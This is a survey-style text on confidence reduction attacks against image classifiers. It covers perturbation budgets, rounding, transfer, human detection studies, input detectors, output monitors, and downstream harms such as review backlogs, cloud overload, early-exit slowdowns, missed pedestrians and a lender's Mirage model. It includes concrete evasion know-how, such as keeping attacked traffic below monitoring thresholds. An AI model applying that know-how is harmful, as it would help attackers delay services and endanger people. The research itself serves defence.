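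A larger budget also did less damage when the attacker had full access to the model, so poor substitute models may not explain the same effect in the black-box attacks on MobileNetV2 and VGG16. In another of Galil and El-Yaniv's tests, the confidence score was based on how much the outputs varied across ten runs of the network with random parts switched off. On MobileNetV2, attacking the softmax score raised AURC × 1,000 from 120 to 624 at a budget of 0.005, but only to 445 at 0.05. When the attack targeted the variation directly, the drop between the same two budgets was smaller, from 453 to 414. These results suggest that the attack does less damage at the larger budget because it takes a single long step.

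### Average confidence and calibration error

The best measurements of the level of the scores, as opposed to their order, come from the random-search attacks of Obadinma and colleagues. They attacked 500 test images from each of three datasets, limiting the size of the change to 0.05 and making up to 1,000 tries per image. One of the datasets, GTSRB, contains German road signs in 43 classes.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Confidence, before → after | ECE, before → after |
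|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.916 → 0.465 | 0.052 → 0.540 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.936 → 0.605 | 0.035 → 0.361 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 97.2% | 0.980 → 0.591 | 0.019 → 0.396 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.882 → 0.404 | 0.064 → 0.572 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.825 → 0.536 | 0.137 → 0.426 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 94.7% | 0.922 → 0.498 | 0.040 → 0.459 |

Average confidence fell by between 29 and 48 percentage points. At a near-tie, confidence is about 50% or lower. ResNet-50 still averaged around 60% on Caltech-101 and on road signs, so the attack must have run out of tries on at least one image in six before reaching a near-tie. Caltech-101 also needed more tries, an average of 334 per image compared with 74 for CIFAR-100.

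Larger networks were not clearly safer. Under the mixed attack on CIFAR-100, average confidence ended at 0.446 for ResNet-18, 0.502 for ResNet-50 and 0.472 for ResNet-152, though the number of tries rose with size, from 53 to 81. The confidence of Swin-Large, a newer design related to ViT, fell from 0.945 to 0.534 under the underconfidence attack.

Obadinma and colleagues also varied the budget from 0.005 to 0.25. ECE rose steeply at first and soon levelled off. The underconfidence attack on ResNet-50 did most of its damage at the low budgets. The effect of the number of tries followed a similar pattern. In the mixed attack, 100 tries were enough to badly miscalibrate ResNet-50.

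The budget curve flattens because the attack must keep the label. Each image has a flipping point, where its label changes, and once an attack has brought the image close to that point, a larger budget doesn't help. Average confidence keeps falling only while some images have not yet come close to their flipping points. On ImageNet, these points are very close to the original images. Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of only about 0.004 to make Inception v3, another image network, mislabel a photograph. A budget of 0.05 is more than ten times that, so the need to keep the label is what limits the attacker.

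### How small the changes are

The smallest change an ordinary image file can store is one brightness level, which is 1/255, or 0.0039. ACE's budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of a level, so rounding removes the change when the attacker saves the image. ACE has no rounding step, so its results at 0.0005, including the doubling of ResNet50's AURC, apply only to an attacker who can feed unrounded values directly into the model.

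A budget of 0.005 is 1.3 levels, so rounding to whole levels alters a change of that size but doesn't remove it. ACE tries steps of 0.005, then 0.0025, then 0.00125. In an image that starts at whole levels, the first two both round to one level and the third rounds to zero. If 0.0025 was the largest step that kept the label, rounding increases it to 0.0039, which might flip the label.

At the other end, 0.05 is nearly 13 levels. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes 8 levels, or 0.031, as a common research budget that is hardly visible, and Ngnawé and colleagues use the same figure. Obadinma and colleagues used 0.05 for their main results, which is about 60% above that standard, but their tests at 0.005 and 0.01 suggest that much of the damage doesn't depend on the larger budget. Cheng and colleagues used 0.03 on the Samoyed photograph, just under the standard.

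Rounding pixel values is a known problem for ordinary attacks that make very small changes. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that rounding can move an image back to its true class if it has only just crossed the boundary. A confidence reduction attack stops before the boundary, so rounding could either restore some of the confidence or push the image into a wrong class.

Attackers can work around this. When rounding weakened their attack, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel value at a time, which always restored it. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. An attacker can also change fewer values by a whole level each. In the linear example, if all the weights were equal, moving 13% of the values by one level would lower the margin as much as moving all of them by 0.0005, a change that rounding would erase. If the weights differed, an attacker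 could change even fewer values by choosing those with the largest weights.

### From lower confidence to a confident mistake

Confidence reduction is the near end of a scale that continues past the tie to a barely wrong label and then to a confidently wrong one. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, κ (kappa), for how far to go. Their attacker looks for a small change that also minimises

$$\max\Bigl(\max_{i\neq w} z_i - z_w,\; -\kappa\Bigr)$$

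where $w$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The expression stops falling once that class leads every other by κ, so there is no reward for going further. With κ at 0, the wrong class only just wins. With two classes, κ is the margin of the wrong label, which puts all the goals on one scale. For the linear example with a clean margin of 4:

| Goal | Margin of the right label | Budget | Output |
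|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4 | 0 | Right, 98.2% |
| Reach the threshold of a 90% gate | 2.2 | 0.018 | Right, 90% |
| Tie (κ = 0) | 0 | 0.040 | 50% each |
| Wrong at the gate's threshold (κ = 2.2) | −2.2 | 0.062 | Wrong, 90% |
| As sure as before, but wrong (κ = 4) | −4 | 0.080 | Wrong, 98.2% |

A gate would reject a wrong label that scores only slightly above the right one, so the tie is a poor point of comparison for a gated system. Getting a wrong label accepted takes a change of 0.062, about 3.4 times the change needed to get the right label rejected. For a clean margin of 8, the ratio falls to about 1.8.

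These ratios matter only when the budget is tight. At 0.03, Cheng and colleagues could either lower the network's confidence or change its label. One change kept the label "Samoyed" at very low confidence, while an ordinary attack of the same size made the network label the dog an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence. An attacker with that budget would need some other reason to keep the label, such as avoiding a check on accuracy.

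### Attacking a model the attacker cannot see

An attacker who wants a wrong label but doesn't know the target model can compensate by aiming for a larger margin κ in favour of that label. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the same training data, made altered images using one, and tried them on the other. The success rate rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Against a network trained with defensive distillation, reaching 100% took a κ of 40. A larger κ requires a larger change to the image. In the linear example, κ = 20 would need a budget of 0.24, six times the budget needed for a tie.

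An attacker trying to lower confidence has much less room for error. To fail a 90% gate without changing the label, the attacker must bring a two-class target's margin to between 0 and 2.20. The gate still accepts the input if the margin stays above that range, and the label flips if it falls below. Aiming for the middle allows the substitute and the target to differ by 1.1 in either direction. Carlini and Wagner's κ of 20 suggests that even closely related models can differ by far more than that, although the figures aren't directly comparable because logit scales vary between networks.

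The black-box attacker in ACE can't see the target's confidence score, but can use label queries to keep the longest step that leaves the label unchanged, which makes low confidence likely. However, that step can require most of the change needed to flip the label, so the attacker can lose most of the benefit of making a smaller change. An attacker who expects rounding or compression to undo part of the change has a similar reason to aim for confidence well below the gate's threshold.

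An attack also transfers better when the substitute models are similar to the target. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a group of five ResNet50s whose averaged output had an AURC × 1,000 of 63.8. With a budget of 0.005, attacks built on substitutes of other designs raised it to 182.1, and attacks built on substitute ResNet50s raised it to 279.1. Cheng and colleagues' examples barely transferred, but each was made on a single network and was not adjusted to the target. ACE's use of several substitutes and its label queries probably account for much of the difference.

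Without label queries, a transferred attack may change the predicted labels and so no longer be a confidence reduction attack. Obadinma and colleagues made examples on ViT and tested them on a model that averages the outputs of ViT and ResNet-50. Under the gradient attack, the combined model's average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637, while its ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. Average confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than the ECE, so accuracy must have been at least 89% before the attack and at most 69% after it, which means the attack changed the predicted labels of at least a fifth of the images. For the random search attack, the same calculation gives an accuracy loss of at least nine percentage points.

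## Who can notice the attack: people, input detectors and output monitors

A confidence reduction attack can get past one kind of check and still be caught by another. A person looks at the image, an input detector runs statistical tests on it, and an output monitor tracks the classifier's scores.

### What the norms measure

Researchers usually limit the size of a change with a norm, a formula that combines all the pixel changes into one number. The perturbation budget ε limits the L-infinity norm, which is the largest single change. The L2 norm measures the overall size of the change, so it also grows with the number of altered pixels. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of 19.4.

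Neither norm follows human vision closely. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people can barely tell a slightly rotated or shifted image from the original, although the norm of the change is large. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) rotated photographs of scenes by two degrees and found an average L2 change of 50.9, more than 2.5 times the maximum that a budget of 0.05 allows. Conversely, a change with a small norm can erase an edge that people need to recognise an object.

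*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with people's judgements of when a difference becomes just noticeable, and none matched. The closest was a norm that adds up the cubes of the changes, but it still left a lot of variation.

Perceptual distances are meant to match human vision more closely by comparing images with a neural network. The best known, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), runs both images through a network and measures how much its internal responses differ. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), LPIPS based on AlexNet, an early image network, had a correlation of 0.94 with how visible people found adversarial changes. Even an untrained network predicted visibility better than the L2 norm. But the 2019 experiment also tested plain norms of a network's internal responses, and these failed like the other measures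 it tested.

### What human studies found

In the largest recent test of whether people notice small pixel changes, Redgrave and Czajka (2025, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*) showed 330 people photographs of birds, some clean and some altered by 1, 2, 4 or 8 brightness levels out of 255. They asked whether each photograph had been tampered with. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but they flagged most of the images altered by 4 levels and over 80% of those altered by 8.

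Other studies found different limits. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs side by side. At 4 levels, the volunteers did no better than chance at picking the altered one. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested an attack on models that interpret both images and text. People flagged 27.4% of the altered images at 8 levels and 42% at 16.

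So the budget alone doesn't determine what people see, and the pattern of the change matters a lot too. The 2026 study also compared four attacks at the same budget of 16 levels. Participants had to pick the 20 most altered images out of 40, and they picked 84% of those made by one attack but only about 30% of those made by each of two others. These percentages rank the attacks but reveal little about how visible each one is on its own, because all 40 images were altered and everyone had to pick half.

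None of these experiments used confidence reduction attacks, so they can be compared with such attacks only by the size of the budget. Galil and El-Yaniv's budget of 0.005 is 1.3 levels, in the range that people mostly missed. Obadinma and colleagues' main results use 0.05, or nearly 13 levels, where the studies disagree widely. Someone looking for tampering might well spot some of those images. The participants in all three studies were looking for it, which makes them more alert than someone doing routine work.

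Whether an attack counts as invisible also depends on how researchers test it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) recoloured parts of images without limiting how much the pixels could change. People saw each altered image beside its original for three seconds and were asked which was real. They chose the altered one 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *SCOOTER* (2025), Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues tested the same attack and five others that change colours or use an image generator. Their 346 participants rated one image at a time on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". To pass, an attack's average rating had to be within 0.2 points of the average for real images, and all six failed.

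The longer viewing time and the choice of network may each explain part of the difference. Fazlija and colleagues chose a network for its resistance to small changes, so fooling it took larger ones. They also point out that failing to find a significant difference between real and altered images doesn't show that the two look alike, which applies to the older work.

### Does the attacker need an invisible change?

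Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubt that invisibility matters much in practice. They looked for a real product or service that an attacker could target only by making an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. People who pirate a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers tolerate the altered picture. Spammers design their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Either method works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

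Part of this objection also applies to confidence reduction. Mud on a road sign would probably lower the classifier's confidence too, and applying it takes less effort than computing a gradient. But Gilmer and colleagues define success as a labelling error. When an evasion attack causes one, the system accepts the wrong label and may never show the image to anyone. A successful confidence reduction attack against a gate may instead send the image straight to a human reviewer. If the reviewer sees mud, the low score makes sense and someone cleans the sign. If the image looks normal, the reviewer confirms the label but sees no reason for the low score.

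Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack can give the attacker better deniability and more time before detection. Redgrave and Czajka add that small changes are more dangerous than large ones where human operators could spot the large ones, because even untrained people can usually see what caused a failure at 8 levels. Invisibility is therefore most useful to an attacker who wants to continue the attack, and of little use to one who needs the classifier to fail only once on a single sign.

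### Detectors that test the input

An input detector is a separate program that tries to tell altered inputs from clean ones. Obadinma and colleagues tested three on attacks against ResNet-50:

- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours, measured inside the network, to estimate in how many independent directions the data vary around it. Attacked inputs tend to give unusual estimates.
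- The Mahalanobis detector models the network's internal features for each class as a bell-shaped cloud. It then measures how far an input lies from the nearest cloud, allowing for the cloud's spread in each direction.
- SpectralDefense splits the image into spatial frequencies, from broad shading to fine texture, and checks their strengths for signs of an attack.

All three feed their measurements to a simple classifier that decides between "attacked" and "clean". The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, so 50 is no better than guessing. In each pair, the first number is for the ordinary attack, which tries to change the label, and the second is for the underconfidence version.

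| Dataset | Detector | Query-based attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LID | 90.1 → 54.2 | 93.7 → 64.5 |
| | Mahalanobis | 99.8 → 90.2 | 99.3 → 83.1 |
| | Spectral | 100 → 70.5 | 100 → 74.9 |
| Caltech-101 | LID | 70.2 → 62.5 | 84.8 → 53.6 |
| | Mahalanobis | 88.9 → 81.9 | 91.6 → 60.1 |
| | Spectral | 98.0 → 59.1 | 93.4 → 67.8 |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | LID | 86.3 → 71.4 | 95.7 → 88.8 |
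| | Mahalanobis | 95.5 → 83.7 | 100 → 94.6 |
| | Spectral | 99.1 → 83.0 | 99.4 → 94.8 |

The underconfidence version was harder to detect in all 18 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied widely. LID performed close to chance against the query-based attack on CIFAR-100, while all three detectors still worked well against the white-box attack on road signs. How hard the attack is to detect therefore depends on the data and the attack method.

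An attack can be hard to detect without being weak. On road signs, the white-box attack lowered average confidence less than the query-based attack did (to 0.752 rather than 0.591), yet it was easier to detect. On Caltech-101, the two attacks were almost equally effective, but the white-box attack was harder to separate from clean images with LID and the Mahalanobis detector.

Some of the drop may come from how Obadinma and colleagues built the attacks. They left out Square Attack's opening pattern, which probably leaves a strong trace in the frequencies, and this could account for some of the spectral detector's fall from 100 to 70.5. Their white-box version also discards most of each step to keep the label unchanged. An attack that kept the label another way might be easier to detect.

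When attacks are rare, even a detector with an AUROC of 90 can raise too many false alarms to be useful. Against the query-based underconfidence attack on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector classified 80.5% of images correctly. If it is equally accurate on clean and attacked images, and 10 in every 1,000 inputs are attacked, it would catch about 8 of the 10 and raise about 193 false alarms. Against the ordinary attack, where its accuracy was 98.9%, it would catch nearly all 10 and raise about 11 false alarms.

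Heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced the decision are unlikely to help detect an attack either. Obadinma and colleagues compared these maps before and after attacks that moved confidence by at least ten percentage points, and saw little or no change.

Kalita and Singh tested a detector that applies six mild changes to the input, such as a slight blur or a two-degree rotation, and checks how much the label and the confidence change. Against ordinary PGD with a budget of 2 levels, the detector had an AUROC of 0.83. Using the classifier's confidence as the detection score gave only 0.37, because the attack made the network more confident in its wrong labels than it was on clean images.

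An attacker who knew about the detector could beat it by also making the prediction stable under the six changes. With a budget of 4 levels, this lowered the AUROC to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the label. That trade-off protects less against confidence reduction, where the attacker wants the label to stay the same. An attacker who only needs the input to fail a 90% gate can leave a margin of about 2, which may be enough for the label to survive a slight blur. An input pushed to a near-tie would be less stable and so easier to catch.

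The confidence score can serve as a detector of confidence reduction attacks, since attacked inputs score much lower than most clean ones. But a gate already rejects inputs with low scores, and rejection is often what the attacker wants. An operator can recognize an attack from low scores only by looking at many of them together.

### Monitors that track the output

Many operators check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a labelled sample. Confidence reduction doesn't change the predicted labels, so this check can't detect it. Average confidence is a better signal and needs no labelled data. It fell from 0.916 to 0.465 under the random-search attack on CIFAR-100, a drop that would be obvious on a plot. However, that figure comes from attacking every image, and the average would fall less if only some were attacked.

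Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions per batch and individual confidences have a standard deviation of 0.15 (an assumed value). Chance alone then moves the batch average by a standard error of 0.15/√1000, or 0.0047. The operator sets an alarm for any batch whose average falls more than three standard errors, or 0.0142, below normal. With clean traffic, that produces a false alarm about once in 740 batches. If the attacker lowers a share $f$ of the predictions by an average of $d$, the batch average falls by $fd$ and reaches the alarm level when

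$$f=\frac{3\sigma}{d\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $n$ the batch size. For a drop of 0.451, this gives 3.2% of traffic, or about 32 predictions. At exactly that share, the alarm goes off about half the time. To be nine-tenths sure of catching the attack, the operator needs it to reach about 5%.

The attacker can avoid triggering the alarm by choosing fewer targets. Ten attacked predictions in a batch move the average by 0.0045, which is within one standard error. An attack on a single camera or customer would never show up in the system-wide average.

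Smaller drops work too. The table shows the share of traffic at which the alarm level is reached:

| Average drop in confidence | 1,000 per batch | 10,000 per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.451 (random search on CIFAR-100) | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.169 (white-box attack on CIFAR-100) | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.04 (from 0.93 to 0.89, just below a 90% gate) | 36% | 11% |

The last row is the most worrying for a gated system. If enough predictions score just above the threshold, an attacker could move a third of a batch just below it without setting off the alarm.

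A monitor that counts rejections deals with this case. If the gate normally rejects 10% of inputs, a batch of 1,000 has 100 rejections on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 28 or 29 extra rejections, which is again about 3% of traffic, however small each drop in confidence is. The attacker can't avoid adding to this count, because the aim is to get inputs rejected. The attacker can still avoid the alarm by choosing fewer targets, although a monitor that adds up small shifts over weeks would eventually detect some of those attacks.

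These calculations assume that only chance moves the average. In real traffic, the average also shifts with the weather, the time of day and the mix of users. If these shifts add a standard deviation of 0.02 to the batch average, the alarm threshold has to be about 0.06 below normal, and the 0.451 attack can reach nearly 14% of traffic before triggering the alarm. Larger batches don't help much here because they average out only the chance variation.

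### Randomised confidences

An operator can plot a histogram of confidence scores as well as their average. The near-ties that the underconfidence attack produces tend to cluster at or just below 50%, and the histogram would show this cluster because a classifier that normally averages 0.916 produces few scores there.

Obadinma and colleagues call the scores from their random confidence attack "more reasonable-looking". The attack gives each image its own random target, so the scores don't cluster at one value. Scores of 0.83 and 0.61 could easily come from two slightly difficult photographs, but dozens of images at 0.49 would be hard to explain that way.

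Random targets, however, do little to hide the attack from a monitor of average confidence. With 100 classes, targets spread evenly between 0.01 and 1 average 0.505, and the attack's measured average was 0.514, a drop of 0.402. The alarm in the example would therefore go off once 3.5% of traffic was attacked, only a slightly larger share than for the plain underconfidence attack. Random targets do make individual scores look more natural, but Obadinma and colleagues left this attack out of their detector comparison, so there is no evidence yet that the altered images are harder to detect.

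To keep the average steady, the attacker would have to raise other scores, which are hard to raise much when the classifier is already confident. The overconfidence attack on the same network raised the average by only 0.08, so it would take between five and six raised predictions to offset each one lowered by 0.451. The attacker would therefore have to alter far more inputs. More elaborate attacks that hold the whole distribution of scores nearly fixed face a similar constraint.

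After an alarm, the operator still has to work out the cause. Fog and an attack both lower confidence, but fog usually makes the classifier less accurate as well, and a confidence reduction attack doesn't. Comparing confidence with accuracy can therefore separate the two. Kalita and Singh needed the same comparison to detect underconfidence in a network they had barely trained. The network was right 79% of the time with an average confidence of 26%, but its predictions were about as stable under mild changes as those of a fully trained network. A system that refers low-confidence cases to people already collects the labels for this check. If reviewers start to find that the classifier was right about an unusually large share of the cases it referred, an attack becomes a more likely explanation than bad weather.

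## What happens when a system acts on the lowered score

Even when a monitor catches the attack, the system has usually acted on some of the lowered scores already. The harm depends on what the system does with a low score. Many systems respond cautiously, by asking a person, giving no answer or spending more time on the input. An object detector instead discards the object, so the same kind of attack can make it miss a pedestrian.

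### Referral to people

A classifier might handle 10,000 cases a day, with a gate that accepts 9,500 and refers 500 to human reviewers, who can handle up to 700. If an attacker pushes 4% of the accepted cases below the confidence threshold, referrals rise by 380 a day. The reviewers then receive 880 cases a day and finish 700, so the backlog grows by 180 a day and reaches 5,400 after 30 days. If they work in order of arrival, a new case then waits nearly eight days.

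All the final decisions may still be correct. The delay most hurts the people with the 500 genuinely uncertain cases, who used to get an answer the same day. They keep waiting after the attack ends because the reviewers can handle only 200 old cases a day and need another 27 days to clear the backlog.

An attack that diverted less than 2.1% of the accepted cases would have made the reviewers busier but caused no backlog, because they have spare capacity for 200 more cases a day. A larger attack would be easy to notice here, since daily referrals vary by chance with a standard deviation of only about 22. If the reviewers could handle only 520 cases a day, however, 40 extra would be enough to create a growing backlog, and an increase that small is harder to notice because it is less than two standard deviations. Noticing the attack also doesn't clear the queue, because the operator still can't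 tell which of the 880 referrals are unnecessary.

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, by Ledda and others, describes a similar scenario in a hospital. A system uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are enough for a diagnosis. An attacker with no medical knowledge raises the uncertainty for every patient, so the system requests unnecessary analyses and may overload the hospital. In their earlier paper, Ledda and colleagues give a smaller example, in which whoever is evaluating a tumour diagnosis has extra work. They also suggest that users might start to ignore the system's output altogether. These scenarios are hypothetical, and neither paper reports an attack of this kind on a real hospital or measures the extra work.

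### Referral to a larger model

Some systems refer uncertain inputs to a larger model instead of a person. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an attack on such a system when many users share the larger model. A small image classifier on the user's device answers in 1.3 milliseconds. If the gap between its top two probabilities is below 0.72, the device sends the image to a cloud model, which takes 27.4 milliseconds. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, the attack raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

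The cloud model can handle about 36.5 images a second. In the simulation, users submit 50 images a second, half of them from attackers. Normally about 23 of the 50 go to the cloud. When the attackers alter their images, without submitting any more of them, all 25 go to the cloud along with about 11.5 from other users, which uses up the cloud model's entire capacity.

The attack delays everyone who shares the queue. Gu and colleagues measured the 99th-percentile delay for other users' cloud requests, which only the slowest 1% exceeded. In their main simulation, the attack made this delay 10.46 times as long. With other arrival patterns, the ratio ranged from 2.26 to 12.8, mostly because the normal delay varied, while the delay under attack was always between 1.6 and 1.8 seconds.

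The small classifier kept its original label on only 33.9% of the images, so this wasn't a pure confidence reduction attack. The altered images also lowered the cloud model's accuracy from 90.6% to 82.4%. An attacker could probably preserve more labels, since the gate requires only a gap below 0.72, not a near-tie.

An attacker who sees only labels can also use the delay to infer where an image was processed, because a slower answer suggests that it went to the cloud. Gu and colleagues tried up to 30 random patterns on each image and checked where each version went, which raised the share of images sent to the cloud to 88.5%. They assumed that the attacker could observe the routing reliably and didn't test this over a real network, where delays vary.

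Protecting the queue can leave some honest users with slower or less accurate answers. Gu and colleagues limited how many requests each user could send to the cloud and gave priority to users who had verified their identity. In a simulated flood, only 0.1% of verified users' cloud requests took longer than 100 milliseconds, compared with 90.5% for honest unverified users. Adding a cap on total unverified traffic nearly eliminated the delays, partly by returning the small model's answer instead of sending requests to the cloud. The estimated accuracy for honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

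### Abstaining classifiers

An abstaining classifier gives no label when its confidence is too low. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, treat this as an acceptable response to an attack. They argue that a medical model's abstention can prompt further tests and that a self-driving car can come to a controlled stop. Their measure of error therefore penalises abstaining only on ordinary inputs, so a confidence reduction attack that made the classifier abstain on every altered input would count as no error.

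Their simplest classifier, which abstains on any input within a distance γ of the boundary between two labels, shows the tradeoff. An attacker who can move an input by at most ε can get a wrong label accepted only if the input starts within ε − γ of the boundary, because it has to end up γ beyond it. To force an abstention, the attacker only has to bring the input within γ of the boundary, which is possible for any correctly classified input that starts within ε + γ. If ε is 0.03 and γ is 0.02, those starting distances are 0.01 and 0.05. Raising γ to 0.03 protects all correctly classified inputs from accepted wrong labels, but lets the attacker force abstentions on inputs up to 0.06 from the boundary.

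If the threshold stays fixed, an attack that only lowers scores mainly reduces coverage. For the error rate to rise much, wrong predictions usually have to score higher too. Galil and El-Yaniv used ACE to raise the scores of SelectiveNet's wrong predictions, and with a budget of 0.005 the error rate among accepted images rose from 0.67% to 8.29%. The network, based on VGG16, accepted 77.8% of the images and was 93.54% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

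The table converts these rates into counts for 10,000 images. It also includes two hypothetical attacks that only lower scores, with the threshold held fixed:

| Attack | Accepted | Wrong among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,780 | 52 | 0.67% |
| Rejects half of all accepted predictions (hypothetical) | 3,890 | 26 | 0.67% |
| Rejects half of the correct accepted predictions (hypothetical) | 3,916 | 52 | 1.3% |
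| ACE, at the original coverage | 7,780 | 645 | 8.29% |

An attacker can raise the error rate among accepted images by removing only correct predictions, but reaching 8.29% this way would leave only about 630 accepted images. ACE reached the same rate without reducing coverage. Under ACE, nearly all of the network's roughly 646 mistakes ended up among the accepted images.

Galil and El-Yaniv measured both error rates at the same coverage, which in practice means resetting the threshold after the attack. An operator might also reset it after a pure confidence reduction attack, to stop the classifier from abstaining so often. If the attacker had lowered confidence far enough on only the correct predictions, restoring the original coverage would make the classifier accept nearly all its mistakes and produce about the same 8.3% error rate.

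### Early-exit networks

An early-exit network has small classifiers attached at several points and stops at the first one that is confident enough. Easy images therefore take less computation than in an ordinary network, which runs all its layers on every input. If an attacker lowers confidence enough at every exit, the early-exit network has to run all its layers too.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, called their version of this attack DeepSloth. They measured how well a network uses its exits on a scale from 0 to 1, which they call efficacy. A network that stops very early on most images scores close to 1, and one that never stops early scores 0. The results below are for a network based on VGG16, tested on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03:

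| Attack | Efficacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 88% |
| DeepSloth | 0.01 | 13% |
| DeepSloth, adjusted to favour the right label | 0.02 | 81% |
| One pattern reused on every image | 0.62 | 65% |
| DeepSloth images made on a different network | 0.63 | 78% |

The standard attack pushes every exit towards equal probabilities for all classes and doesn't try to preserve the label. A version that slightly favours the right label preserved most of the accuracy and barely weakened the slowdown, so it comes close to a pure confidence reduction attack.

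Ordinary evasion attacks often made the networks stop sooner instead. On MobileNet, one such attack raised efficacy from 0.83 to 0.93 while cutting accuracy to 3%. The network had become confident in a wrong label at an early exit.

The slowdown matters more when the network is split between a device and the cloud. Hong and colleagues placed the layers up to the first exit on the device and the rest in the cloud, with a round trip of about 11 milliseconds. Their attack produced these changes:

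| Images | Sent to the cloud, before → after | Average delay, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% → 96% | 0.5 → about 11 ms |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67% → 99.97% | 7.4 → about 11 ms |

The attack increased the delay about 20-fold on CIFAR-10 but only 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet, whose harder images already required the cloud most of the time. The attack can only remove the time that early exits save. Whoever runs the cloud model has to do the extra computing, and the user waits longer for an answer.

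Hong and colleagues summarise the effect as a 1.5- to 5-fold amplification of latency. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that this figure compares the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image, not with the normal delay. They also cover later attacks on early-exit language models, including SAME, which slowed several models by up to five times. Ordinary attacks on text classifiers sometimes slowed these models as a side effect, unlike the evasion attacks that made image networks stop sooner. Gu, Gao and colleagues argue that whether a slowdown causes a failure depends on the rest of the system, including how much spare time it has, whether delays build up in a queue and what it does when an answer arrives late.

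### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds, gives each box a confidence score, and discards every box below a threshold. If an object's score falls below that threshold, the system acts as if the object weren't there. A classifier whose confidence falls still outputs a label that someone can check.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, measured this by pasting patches over the centre of the body in images of people, leaving the head and limbs visible. They trained each patch to lower the detector's highest "person" score. Each side of the patch was half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. They counted only images in which the detector still found the person behind a plain grey patch, so that they would not attribute misses caused by covering part of the body to the attack.

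With the usual threshold of 0.5, the patch made YOLO11s, a small modern detector, fail on 78.3% of these images. The detector produced no box on 72.8% and put the box in the wrong place on the other 5.5%. It failed on 86.1% of street scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, although the patch had been trained on other kinds of photographs. YOLO-World, which finds objects by matching image regions to a text description, was less vulnerable and failed on 18.2% of the original test images.

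These patches are large and easy to see, unlike the small pixel changes in most confidence reduction attacks. Liang and colleagues also had full access to each detector and added the patches digitally, so the results don't show how well a printed patch would work in front of a camera. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) gives an example with small distortions. After repeated changes to one image, the detector YOLOv8 found no objects at a threshold of 0.50, though it still found some, inaccurately, at 0.25.

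When a detector misses a pedestrian on a real road, the car cannot identify the mistake unless another sensor or an earlier video frame shows the pedestrian, because it is normal for a detector to find nobody. The undetected mistake puts the pedestrian at risk. Liang and colleagues consider a missing box less dangerous than a misplaced one, because a system that receives no box can identify the failure. This is true in their tests because every image contains exactly one person.

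### When the owner lowers the score

In the attacks so far, an outsider changes the input. A model's owner can instead change the model so that it reports low confidence for chosen people. *Confidential Guardian* describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The model labels them "uncertain", and the lender sends them through a long review or asks for more documents until some give up, so regulators see fewer outright refusals.

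The study's attack, Mirage, works by further training. Outside the chosen group, the model trains normally. Inside it, training pulls the output towards nearly equal probabilities, with a small lead $a$ for the right class. With $K$ classes, the target for the right class is

$$a+\frac{1-a}{K}$$

and each other class gets $(1-a)/K$. For a loan model with two classes and a lead of 0.2, the targets are 60% and 40%. The right label still wins, but a gate set at 80% would reject it. Cheng and colleagues' attack aims for the same kind of output by changing the image, whereas Mirage changes the model.

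In one test, the model predicted whether borrowers would repay. The targets were people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6% before Mirage and 93.7% after, and overall accuracy also barely changed. Checking accuracy would therefore miss the discrimination. Checking for altered inputs would also miss it, because the applications are genuine.

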